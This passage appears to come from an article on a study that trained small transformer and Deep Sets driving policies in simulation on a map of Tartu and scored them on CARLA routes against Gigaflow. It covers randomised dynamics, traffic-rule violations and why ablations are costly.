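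Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to deploy their car. They trained two small networks, a transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets. The table shows driving scores out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator.

| Routes | Gigaflow | Transformer | Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 93 | 29 | 30 |
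| LAV | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |

Two hidden factors, randomised between 0.9 and 1.1 for each simulated car, scaled the policy's steering and acceleration commands. Without this randomisation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way. This is clear evidence that randomised dynamics can help a policy transfer to another simulator, though the researchers don't report the effect of each factor separately.

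Training among other cars also seems to have worked, because the transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. Many of its failures involved traffic rules. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the reward included nothing for stopping at stop signs, and varying the reward weights couldn't teach the transformer to do it. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the car had nobody to give way to.

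The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the incoming lane, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.

The researchers can't fully explain the gap to Gigaflow. They believe Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy rarely ran a red light. Gigaflow also trained on CARLA's own maps, used a network about ten times as large, and had different rewards and a different network design. Even the two Tartu networks had unequal experience, with Deep Sets collecting 630 years of simulated driving and the transformer 57 in similar training time.

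Removing one part at a time wouldn't fully settle such questions. Suppose a driving policy scores 20 without randomised dynamics or varied reward weights, 30 with only one of them, and 90 with both. Removing either part from the full system lowers the score by 60 points, so adding the two effects gives 120 points, although the parts together raised the score by only 70. To detect this, researchers have to train all four versions. Each Tartu network took 8 to 10 days on one of Nvidia's B200 processors, so testing just two parts this way, with five random seeds per version, would take about 180 processor-days.
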